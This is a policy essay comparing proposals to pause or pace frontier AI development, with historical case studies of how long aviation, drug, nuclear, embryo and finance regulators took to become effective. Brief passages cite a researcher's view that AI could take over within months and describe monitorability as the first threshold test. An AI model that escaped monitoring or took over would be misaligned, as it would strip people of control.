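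No government has agreed to a long pause, so nobody has yet had to maintain support for one. In the July version of their proposed agreement, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) wrote that the political will for it still did not exist. Their staged plan lets governments start with less demanding steps, such as setting up hotlines and tracking AI chips, which would be useful even if a full halt never followed.

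## The case for building oversight while development continues

Governments could hire inspectors, pay for research on safety tests and require incident reports without stopping any training runs. Some people think governments should start with these measures, because a pause would have serious downsides and a regulator can do much of its early work without one. They disagree about whether governments should also use rules to slow development in the meantime.

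### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to prepare to regulate AI before deciding how strictly to do it. They start from four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to control it.
3. A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight.
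4. The institutions to provide that oversight will take years to build.

If all four are true, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will start too late. But detailed rules written now will probably be the wrong ones, and rules are hard to get rid of. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

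Winter and Bullock would have governments recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and give agencies flexible powers to use if a serious danger appears. Taxpayers would bear almost all of the cost. They think governments should be willing to spend almost without limit, since even a 5% chance of making the transition to powerful AI go better would justify the money. They seem to underestimate the practical obstacles, because a large budget can't quickly create more experts, and it may be difficult to persuade a legislature to grant powers before most of its members see a need for them.

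Still, preparing early could save a lot of time. The invented battery inspectorate took 30 months after the fire to make its first binding decision, and 22 of those months passed before it opened. With staff and unused powers already in place on the day of the fire, it might have refused its first licence before the end of the year.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, offered a more detailed list in August 2026. IFP was responding to a letter from over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, who wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research, in which AI models do the work of improving AI. Its 23 recommendations include:

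- laws that make companies disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers
- at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, and permission for it to advise senior officials directly
- a consortium of CAISI and industry to develop technology for checking how companies and countries use AI chips, including a data centre that outsiders can fully verify
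- more spending on defences against cyberattacks and biological threats
- joint guidelines with China on managing rapid growth in AI capabilities

Seven of the 23 are about extending America's lead, through tighter export controls, better protection against theft, and more electricity and data centres.

IFP would slow research only if a particular danger appeared. Officials would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety work or to new uses for existing models. IFP also worries that, without preparation, a frightened public could push politicians into crude measures such as a broad ban on data centres.

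One of IFP's criteria for choosing the 23 recommendations was to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. This fear is reasonable, but the recommendations would create a well-informed office without themselves giving any agency the power to block a new model. The work on chips might be the most useful part, since inspectors would need the same technology to enforce a pause.

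Another argument for building oversight during development, from Holden Karnofsky, is that people learn to manage risks by trying. His *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) argues that research alone could easily take decades to produce mature methods. He would rather have companies adopt rough commitments, find out where they fail and keep revising them, as they do with their products. In 2023 he thought that stopping would be right if everyone shared his views, but his 2024 advice is for a world that hasn't stopped. It also suits companies better than regulators. A company can rewrite its own policy every few months, but if that policy were law, regulators would have to establish exactly which version the company had broken before fining it.

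### Would it be ready in time?

Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption can also count against them, because if institutions take years to build, powerful AI may arrive first. IFP cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. If governments had begun building an institution in April 2026, when *Radical Optionality* came out, and it took three years, it would not be ready until April 2029.

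Some people think there is even less time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Others expect slower change. IFP mentions a simple forecast by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It also notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up in AI progress as of August 2026. A regulator that takes three years to set up would be ready well before the date in METR's forecast, but far too late if AI takes over as soon as Christiano thinks it could.

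Winter and Bullock reply that a treaty banning frontier development has "no realistic chance" of becoming law soon, so even people who want one should support building capacity now. This is a good argument about what to do first, but it doesn't show that capacity will be enough, and Winter and Bullock accept that a time may come when it isn't. A government in that position would need a way to gain time, and several AI executives now propose gaining it through rules that slow development.

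### A standards body and 30 days' notice

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. Under his proposal, the frontier companies could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks. Semafor reported that he was also open to a mandated pause, so he only partly belongs with those who reject one.

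Like other release delays, this one wouldn't slow work on the next model, and the company could even use the finished model to help build the next one. Thirty days would also be a tight deadline for a new public body. OpenAI spent 25 days on its extra testing and security work on Astra, even though it used its own engineers and already knew the model.

Hassabis and his team have been planning the body as a public-private partnership. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, thinks this would give AI companies too much influence over how it is run, funded and organised. She argues that companies that profit from AI shouldn't be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts. She also asks whether American antitrust law, which forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict production, would allow them to slow down together. Ramos would like a slowdown or pause, but wants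 governments to call for it and use the time to build public expertise.

The antitrust problem is fairly simple to solve if the government is willing to help, since a legislature can exempt safety agreements or impose the limits itself. The companies' influence over the oversight body is harder to deal with, because the body would need their experts. But it could borrow those experts and still have a board that the government appoints and a budget that the companies don't control.

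### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September, mostly asked companies to act. He thought slowing down enough to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his steps: first, companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wanted companies to start setting standards immediately because laws take time.

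In November he outlined a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a detailed account of its five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block training and internal use as well as release.
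3. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, much as bank supervisors do.
4. Companies wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
5. Regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

States could pass stricter laws, and a company that complied could still be liable for harm it caused. This answers part of Ramos's objection, which she made before the second essay appeared. Under the outlined law, the companies would no longer control the overseer, but they would still have many chances to influence the details.

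A company could also obey such a law without taking it seriously. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the risk assessments but doubts that anyone can write a requirement that a reluctant company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law and keeps another as its own policy. The power to block training would matter much more than the reports if regulators were willing to use it on incomplete evidence.

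Amodei gives a good reason for wanting a law, which is that even if most companies behave well, one that doesn't could put the public at risk (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligence, disagrees with Amodei on much else but also prefers laws to voluntary promises. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as writing, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

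### How a waiting period works

The fourth principle, the most specific, would require a wait of 60 to 90 days each time a company finishes a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors. During the wait, the company couldn't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It could use the model for safety and security work, and its staff could continue their other research with older models. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

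Unlike a moratorium, which stops training, a waiting period restricts what a company can do with a model it has already trained.

| Rule | What starts it | What has to stop | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause | A set date | Training above a stated size | A set date |
| Notice before launch (Hassabis) | A finished model | Public launch | After 30 days, unless the body finds major risks |
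| Waiting period (Amodei) | Each much more capable model | Using that model to improve later ones | After 60 to 90 days, or later if an agency extends it |
| Capability threshold (Amodei, OpenAI) | A model reaches a stated level | Progress beyond that level | When safeguards are good enough |

A 60-day wait delays research by less than 60 days, because the company keeps working. Suppose the new model would make research *r* times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of *w* days, the company does research that the new model would have finished in *w*/*r* days, so it loses

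*w* − *w*/*r* days.

A 60-day wait delays research by 20 days if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and by 40 days if it makes research three times as fast. The rule therefore has little effect when models improve gradually, and more when each is much better than the last.

The delays add up over several AI models, but the total is small. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are small because the best model a company is already using is only slightly behind the new one. The figures depend on a speculative model, but this explanation holds more generally.

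Anthropic has chosen a 14-day delay for its own experiment. Amodei says that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting immediately on the next generation, and that the company may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He optimistically assumes that Anthropic would need six more generations of models once AI was improving itself. Six 14-day delays would add 84 days, even if all research stopped during them.

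Häggström is right that a 60-day waiting period buys very little time to set up a regulator, but it is a sensible precaution against a sudden acceleration in AI development. In the worst cases that IFP considers, AI makes a large jump in ability every week or every day. If each model helps to build the next, a 60-day wait would limit the sequence to about six models a year, however fast the models worked. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

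The law would also be difficult to enforce. Evaluators would have to distinguish research that makes models safer from research that makes them more capable, and some work does both. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it easier to control and also more useful for AI research. The law would have to cover customers too, or a rival could buy access to the new model and use it to improve its own models.

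### Thresholds without numbers

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published a proposal titled *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first test would concern monitorability, or whether people can still follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

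OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so lower scores are better. Companies could compare scores only if they all used the same text and none had trained their models on it.

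Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure danger. It follows pretraining fairly closely, but post-training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and would probably have to rely mostly on the others.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested a yearly limit on capability growth and an international authority to inspect AI projects.

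In OpenAI's defence, companies need a common scale before they can agree on a limit, and OpenAI has published its own perplexity scores to help create that scale. But until someone sets and enforces a limit, each company decides for itself when to stop. OpenAI complains that it already makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Amodei's thresholds also have no values yet, though he wants a qualified agency such as CAISI to set them.

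If the thresholds became law, they could work much like a conditional pause for any company that reached one without adequate safeguards. The main difference from PauseAI's plan is that training would continue until a model reached a threshold. How much this matters depends on where the agency set the first threshold.

### Why Amodei doesn't want a pause

Amodei's proposed law could stop some training, but he calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

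The argument from benefits is stronger against a pause of decades than against one of six months, which would delay new medicines by about six months at most. People who want a long pause dispute the belief that developers can build AI safely, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation in the essay of why Amodei holds it or how he would find out that he was wrong. Amodei also runs a company that would lose money in a pause, which doesn't make him wrong but is a reason to want the explanation.

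The argument about authoritarian states is mainly about China, and it applies to a slowdown as well as a pause. Amodei estimates that American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown that delayed American companies by "an extra year or two" could erase the lead. He would protect it with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei allows, partly because he doubts that China would go on to advance the frontier very far by itself.

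Lifland (2026), speaking for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei would keep development going while the United States pursued talks with China, but a two-year slowdown would probably need either export controls that hold China back much further or the kind of agreement Lifland wants.

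## How long regulators took to build in other technologies

People on every side of the pause debate mostly guess at how long a government needs to build a regulator, but older technologies offer some evidence. The United States issued its first aircraft certificate ten months after passing its first aviation law. Its review of old medicines began in 1966 and was still unfinished in 2022. These cases, and others from nuclear power, embryo research and consumer finance, can be described with the same five dates as the invented battery inspectorate: trigger, mandate, opening, first binding decision and full coverage.

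### The first pilot licences

In the 1920s many Americans feared chaos as unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots filled the skies, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's biography *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. Pressure for the Air Commerce Act, which President Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926, came largely from the industry, whose leaders thought aviation would not reach its commercial potential without federal rules. No single accident led to the Act.

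MacCracken, a lawyer and pilot who had helped draft the act, took charge of the new Aeronautics Branch on 11 August. He didn't have to build all of it. Only two of its five main units were structurally part of the branch, according to the FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator*. The Bureau of Lighthouses housed the airways division, the Bureau of Standards did the research, and the Coast and Geodetic Survey made the maps. Congress also allowed the President to lend the department Army Air Corps officers for up to a year.

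The first rules took effect on 31 December 1926, after many meetings with pilots, manufacturers and the armed forces. Commercial aircraft and their pilots and mechanics needed licences. People already in the business had until 1 March 1927 to apply, later extended to 1 May, and could carry on as before until 1 July while they waited. Anyone who failed to apply risked a $500 fine. The branch made its first general amendments in March, less than three months after the rules took effect.

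US federal regulators issued their first aircraft type certificate, for a three-seat biplane, on 29 March 1927, eight weeks after the manufacturer applied, according to *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*. A week later they issued their first pilot licence to MacCracken, the head of the agency.

Nineteen months after the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the US Aeronautics Branch had licensed fewer than two in five of the pilots who had applied. *Rules of the road* (Parks, 2015) reports that by the end of 1927 the branch had licensed 1,572 pilots, while another 2,573 applicants were still waiting.

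If the government had paused commercial flying for six months when Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, the pause would have ended about six weeks before any rules took effect. A one-year pause would have lasted until after the first certificate and the first licence were issued. But the government never stopped commercial flying. It let applicants keep working while it built the regulatory system, which is roughly what opponents of an AI pause recommend.

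### A second aviation agency

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. FAA historians write that the accident showed how little anyone had done about the risk of collisions, although air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War. Congress created the FAA, then called the Federal Aviation Agency, 26 months after the accident.

The 26-month figure counts from the Grand Canyon collision. *Air Law*, a law review article on the 1958 act, starts earlier, in February 1956, when President Eisenhower appointed an adviser on aviation facilities. In May 1957, the adviser's report recommended an independent agency by 1959. Military jets then hit two more airliners in April and May 1958. A senator introduced a bill the day after the May collision, and Eisenhower signed it 94 days later. The law took 30 months, 26 months or three months,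 depending on which event starts the count, and each figure is defensible.

The US Federal Aviation Agency opened on 31 December 1958, 60 days after its first Administrator took office, as the Federal Aviation Act required. It absorbed the older Civil Aeronautics Administration, including its regional offices, and some of the Civil Aeronautics Board's rule-writing staff. Work on certificates could continue through the change, so the date of the agency's first binding decision would not show how long it took to start regulating. By January 1961 it had 40,000 employees, according to FAA historians, a number it could hardly have recruited from scratch in two years.

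Officials also acted before the new agency existed. On 28 May 1958, eight days after the second crash, the Civil Aeronautics Board authorised a ban on visual flying along selected high-altitude routes, whatever the weather. Pilots there would need prior approval from air traffic control. The FAA's chronology records that the first five routes began on a trial basis on 15 June and that the new agency made them permanent fifteen months later. The temporary measure took effect 26 days after the crash because a regulator with the necessary powers already existed.

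Collisions continued under the new agency. In December 1960 two airliners collided over Brooklyn, killing all 128 people on board and eight on the ground, after which the agency tightened its rules again.

### Medicines, new and old

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for a new drug law in 1933, but the bill stalled in Congress for five years. In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Existing law did not require the company to test the product for safety before selling it.

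President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about nine months after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) notes that most disagreements about the bill had been settled by 1937. The disaster persuaded Congress to pass a bill that was nearly ready. Without the earlier drafting, nine months might not have been enough.

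The FDA already existed, but its job changed from confiscating bad drugs to evaluating new ones before sale, as *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* describes. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress ended this automatic approval. The FDA now had to make a positive decision, within 180 days or however long its review required, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

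When a regulator is overworked, products go on sale unreviewed if the law allows them by default, and are delayed if the law requires approval first. Hassabis's proposal for 30 days' notice before an AI launch resembles the 1938 US drug law, since a launch would go ahead unless the standards body found major risks. Amodei's proposal would let a regulator block models, but its effect would still depend heavily on whether a model could launch before the regulator had finished its review.

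The 1962 amendments also required proof that drugs worked. The FDA could apply this requirement to new drugs as applications arrived, but it also had to review more than 3,400 drugs it had approved on evidence of safety alone, as the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains. It asked outside experts to do the review. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council*, their study began in April 1966, three and a half years after the law passed, and ran until 1969.

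The FDA then had to act on the results. By 1984 it had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided. A list from August 2006 still had 17 open items (Karst, 2016, *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*). In August 2022, nearly sixty years after the law, the FDA said that a few cases remained open and that those drugs could stay on sale in the meantime.

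An AI regulator would face the same problem on a smaller scale with models already on sale. It should probably start with new models and set a date by which old ones must pass review or be withdrawn, so that old models could not stay on sale indefinitely while under review.

### Nuclear power at home and abroad

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1954 allowed American companies to own nuclear reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had run the weapons programme since 1947, became the licensing authority. It published its main licensing rules in January 1956 and issued the first construction permits for privately owned power stations that May, 20 months after the act.

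The US Atomic Energy Commission required one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so it could make its first decision before the evidence on safety was complete. In August 1956 it allowed construction of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, although its safety advisers had doubted that the information was sufficient. An AI regulator could also approve a training run first and decide later whether the model could be used. But a company that had spent billions on the model would push hard for approval, and a model can be dangerous inside the company before anyone approves its release.

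Using the existing Atomic Energy Commission to regulate nuclear power saved time, but the commission also had to promote the industry. Many critics thought it could not do both properly, and in 1974 Congress split the two roles between separate agencies. An AI regulator could have a similar problem if it sat in a department whose main aim was to help American companies beat foreign competitors.

International regulation took longer. Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency to the United Nations in December 1953, and the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into force in July 1957. The agency adopted its first system of safeguards, meaning checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, in 1961. Many countries agreed to checks on all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

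Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that the nuclear regime took decades and expects an equivalent for AI to take similarly long, though governments could build it in small steps. He is optimistic partly because many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. That should make chips easier to track, but it does little to speed up negotiation between governments, which caused most of the delay in setting up the IAEA.

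### Embryos and mortgages

Britain took much longer to regulate embryo research, although no disaster had divided opinion there and nobody doubted that the government could act. In July 1982, four years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), ministers set up an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended a licensing authority and a ban on research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament passed the law in November 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began licensing in August 1991.

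Research continued during these nine years. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. It inspected clinics and approved research projects, though it had no legal powers. When the statutory authority opened, it could draw on the voluntary body's six years of experience.

Researchers had a strong reason to cooperate, because many members of Parliament wanted to ban their work. Voluntary oversight of AI may work less well while companies have little reason to fear a ban. People who disagreed deeply about the moral status of an embryo could still agree on whether it had passed the 14-day limit. AI regulators might find similar limits useful where they lack a reliable test for danger, even if the limits are somewhat arbitrary.

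The US Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in response to the 2008 financial crisis, to regulate mortgages, credit cards and other loans. The law passed in July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The bureau opened a year later with staff and rules from several older agencies, and announced its first penalty, against the bank Capital One, in July 2012.

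The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, just inside the deadline Congress had set in the Dodd-Frank Act. If the bureau had missed it, the act's mortgage requirements would have taken effect anyway, without the details lenders needed to comply, so lenders had little to gain from delay. A pause with a fixed end date lacks this incentive because it expires whether or not rules are ready. The mortgage deadline also did not require any company to stop lending. A rule on small-business lending data, which the same act required without a firm deadline, took until 2023, after campaigners had sued for a timetable.

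### The cases side by side

The intervals below are in months and rounded.

| Case | Trigger | Trigger to mandate | Mandate to opening | Mandate to first binding decision | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation, 1926 | No clear date | – | 3 | 10 | Unfinished after 19 months |
| US aviation, 1958 | Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | 26 | 4 | 4 (inherited work) | Inherited |
| US drugs, 1938 | Elixir deaths, autumn 1937 | 9 | 0 (existing agency) | No clear date | New drugs only |
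| US drugs, 1962 | Withdrawal of thalidomide in West Germany, November 1961 | 10 | 0 (existing agency) | No clear date | Unfinished after almost 60 years |
| US nuclear power | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | 9 | 0 (existing agency) | 20 (power stations) | Few civil reactors to catch up on |
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | 44 | About 3 | 42 (first safeguards system) | Still not every country |
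| UK embryo research | Warnock inquiry, July 1982 | 100 | 9 | 9 | Few clinics, many already inspected |
| US consumer finance | Lehman collapse, September 2008 | 22 | 12 | 24 | Continuous, with no end point |

If a pause had begun at the mandate, one year would have been long enough for a first decision in three or four of these cases. Six months would have been enough only where an existing agency continued under a new name or with new powers. If the pause had begun at the trigger, even a year would have been too short to open almost any new agency. The main exception is the 1958 agency, if the trigger is taken to be that spring's collisions.

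### How the United States makes a rule

American agencies follow a set procedure when they write rules. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) describes it in detail (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress). For an important rule, the main steps are:

1. Staff identify a problem, gather evidence and get their managers' approval to begin.
2. Lawyers, economists and technical specialists draft a proposed rule and analyse its effects.
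3. A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, reviews the draft and consults other departments.
4. The agency publishes the proposal and invites comments from the public.
5. The agency answers the comments, changes the rule where necessary and sends it back to the White House.
6. The agency publishes the final rule, with the date on which it takes effect.

People who object to the final rule can then sue, and a court may suspend it or strike it down. Pilots sued when the new aviation agency barred them from flying airliners after the age of 60. The rule took effect in March 1960, and the case ended in the agency's favor at the Supreme Court in June 1961.

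The White House normally has 90 days for each regulatory review, with possible extensions. Reviews averaged 50 days between 1994 and 2011, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States. Two reviews at that speed would take more than half of a six-month pause.

GAO also timed 16 important final rules issued between January 2006 and May 2008, choosing two at random from each of eight offices in four agencies. On average, the rules took just over four years from start to finish.

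| Agency | Rules | Average (years) | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 4 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Department of Transportation | 4 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 4 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| FDA | 4 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 13.9 |

Of the 16 rules, the slowest covered prescription drug labels. The fastest, on electronic shareholder forums, took eight months, and the median was about three years and five months. None of them would have fitted into a six-month pause.

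GAO warns that the sample does not represent all agencies or all rules. The start dates are the agencies' best estimates, and staff sometimes worked on a problem for years before the rulemaking officially began. But most of these rules were not emergencies, so an agency that treated AI as its top priority could probably finish much faster than the average.

A Department of Transportation rule on human space flight is perhaps the closest match to AI, since both are new technologies with few companies. The rule took 11 months to reach a proposal and another year to become final. If a proposal had been ready on the first day of a one-year pause, the pause might have been just long enough to finish the rule.

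That head start would help with most rules. In most of GAO's cases, the work before the proposal took at least as long as everything after it. One FDA rule, on products that damage the ozone layer, took 11 months even though the agency published the proposal and the final rule on the same day. Governments that want to use a short pause well should therefore draft their rules before it starts.

### Ways to go faster

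Agencies can regulate faster by issuing interim rules, which avoid the wait between a proposal and a final rule. American law allows an agency to skip advance public comment when it has "good cause", for example because waiting would be dangerous. It also exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from the comment requirement. In December 2011 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reissued most of its inherited rules as interim rules. In October 2022 the Commerce Department used an interim rule to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the rule's main provisions took effect within two weeks.

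An agency can move even faster when it gives an order about a particular product. On 17 March 1960 a Lockheed Electra airliner lost a wing and crashed in Indiana, killing all 63 people on board. Three days later the Federal Aviation Agency cut the top speed of similar Electras from 373 to 316 miles an hour. On 25 March, before anyone had established the cause, it cut the limit to 259 and ordered inspections. It rejected advice to ground the aircraft that had not been inspected. An AI regulator could respond to an accident in a similar way, by restricting what a model may do while researchers find the cause.

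All these shortcuts need a law that authorizes them, and courts may decide that an old law doesn't. In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued an emergency rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid or tested. The Supreme Court blocked it ten weeks later because it thought Congress had not given the agency such broad authority. Courts could also block an emergency pause on AI training that relied on an old law, possibly less than halfway through a six-month pause.

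Once a law has passed, building on an existing organisation saves the most time. In 1926 MacCracken had the lighthouse service to draw on, and the 1958 agency started with almost everything it needed. In the United States, the obvious organisation to build on for AI is CAISI, the government's AI testing office. It has no licensing staff or rulebook to hand over, so the 1926 case is a better guide than the 1958 one.

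GAO reports that statutory or judicial deadlines may also speed up rulemaking, partly because managers move staff from other work to the rules with deadlines. The mortgage rules suggest that a deadline works best when missing it has consequences the regulated companies dislike.

A recent disaster can get a law through Congress in months, but people had already done much of the preparation for the 1938 and 1958 laws. An industry's wish for rules can also be enough, as it was for the aviation act of 1926. A pause by itself produces neither kind of pressure. It might reduce the pressure to legislate, if voters conclude that somebody has dealt with the danger.

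### The regulators that nobody built

The table includes only attempts that succeeded. By the summer of 1937, the American drug bill had spent four years in Congress without passing and would have looked like a failure. If nobody had sold the elixir, the bill might never have passed, and the table would not include it.

Counting only the countries that built a regulator can understate how long it takes. IVF is an example. Britain had a national authority that licenses embryo research nine years after it set up the Warnock inquiry in 1982. The United States still has no such authority, more than forty years after its first IVF baby was born in 1981.

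Suppose there have been ten campaigns for new regulators. Four succeeded, after one, two, three and four years, and the other six still had no regulator after ten years. The successful campaigns took two and a half years on average, but judging by all ten, a new campaign would have only about a 40% chance of producing a regulator within four years, or even within ten.

GAO's figures have the same bias because GAO sampled only final rules, which left out rules that agencies had abandoned or were still drafting in 2008. The true time from starting a rule to finishing it is therefore probably longer than four years, by an unknown amount.

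There is some bias in the other direction, because historians write more about large agencies and famous laws than about small offices that take on a new duty and begin work within weeks. The 1958 flight routes and the Electra speed limits would not appear in most lists of new regulators, yet they protected passengers sooner than any new agency could have.

Whether a government planning an AI pause can get a law passed may matter more than how quickly a regulator can act on it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a legislature passes a law early in a one-year pause and, if it does, a 50% chance that the new regulator makes its first decision before the pause ends. The chance of both is 15%. If the law were in place before the pause started, the chance of a decision in time would be 50%, even if the regulator worked no faster.

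## How long auditing and certification take to work

A regulator can issue licences before anyone has good evidence that the products are safe, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did with the Fermi reactor. Audits and certificates are supposed to provide that evidence. Making them work often takes longer than setting up the regulator, because they depend on tests and on trained people outside the government.

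### What makes a certificate worth having

A safety certificate on a motorcycle helmet is useful to a buyer only if several things are true:

- The standard is measurable. For example, it limits the force that reaches a dummy's head when the helmet drops from a set height.
- The test is valid, meaning that helmets that pass it protect people better in real crashes.
- Enough laboratories have the equipment and official permission to run the test.
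- The laboratories are independent, so they don't lose income when a helmet fails.
- A helmet that fails can't go on sale.

A standard can be measurable even if the test is not valid. If a government certified helmets by weight, every laboratory would get the same result, but riders would learn very little about safety. They might not notice, since a certificate based on a bad test looks much like one based on a good test.

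### Inspecting the auditors

Until 2002, American accountants mostly regulated themselves. Then the energy company Enron and several others turned out to have published false accounts that their auditors had approved. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, about nine months after the Enron scandal began. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors.

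The board opened on 6 January 2003, five months after the law passed, according to a PCAOB speech from October 2004. It saved a lot of time by adopting the profession's existing auditing standards as interim standards and leaving its review of each one until later. From 22 October 2003, American firms had to be registered with the board to audit a public company, according to the PCAOB's *The First 500 Days*. The board therefore made its first binding decisions, the registrations, within 15 months of the law's passage.

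Inspections began even earlier because the four largest firms agreed to them. These limited inspections ran from June to December 2003, according to PCAOB's *Board Releases Reports on 2003 Limited Inspections of Big Four Accounting Firms* (2004). Inspectors looked at about 16 audits at each firm and found significant problems that the auditors had missed (Accounting Today, 2004). At least 20 companies then corrected their published accounts. Full inspections started in May 2004, about 21 months after the law (*PCAOB starts full inspections of auditing*).

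The board had to inspect the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Compliance Week counted roughly 900 firms subject to inspection, and the board inspected 99 of them in 2004. At that rate, inspecting every firm once would have taken about nine years, though the board planned to speed up.

The PCAOB had inspectors at work within 11 months of the law that created it, which is encouraging for people who want AI audits quickly. AI companies that had agreed to pause could also agree to early inspections. But the PCAOB could hire experienced accountants and check audits against existing accounting rules. An AI inspector would have much less to check against.

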